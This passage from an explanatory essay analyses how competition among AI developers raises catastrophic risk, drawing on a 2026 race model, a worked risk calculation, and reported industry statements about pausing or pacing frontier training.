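However, harm in this model comes gradually from using a bad technology, and no single event ends the process. If the first visible harm were the catastrophe itself, expanding the technology would give no useful warning, and the regulator would have to rely on waiting and on other evidence. The model also has only one company, so no competitor can gain by breaking the limit first.

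### What happens when developers race

More developers can mean more total risk even if each is as careful as before, because society is exposed to the risk from all of them. Competition may also make each one less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, they put more into speed, and the first system to arrive is more likely to be disastrous.

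When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Each would prefer that nobody won, but staying out wouldn't stop the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

Suppose four companies each run an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 34%. If one withdraws, the total falls to 27%. If the other three also lower their risks to 8% each because they face less competition, it falls to 22%. But if they hurry because they see a chance to win, raising their risks to 13% each, the total returns to 34%.

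AI companies say they face this problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all.

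Anthropic, acting on its own, temporarily changed its pace in September 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but he also wanted verifiable limits for all leading developers and serious safety work in the time gained.

Gan cites an essay from the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slower progress could allow a year or two for safety research and testing.

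A much shorter delay would hardly change the state risk. At 1% a month, three extra days would add about 0.1 percentage points. But even a short delay could matter if a company used it to make its next model much safer, or if other companies followed its example.
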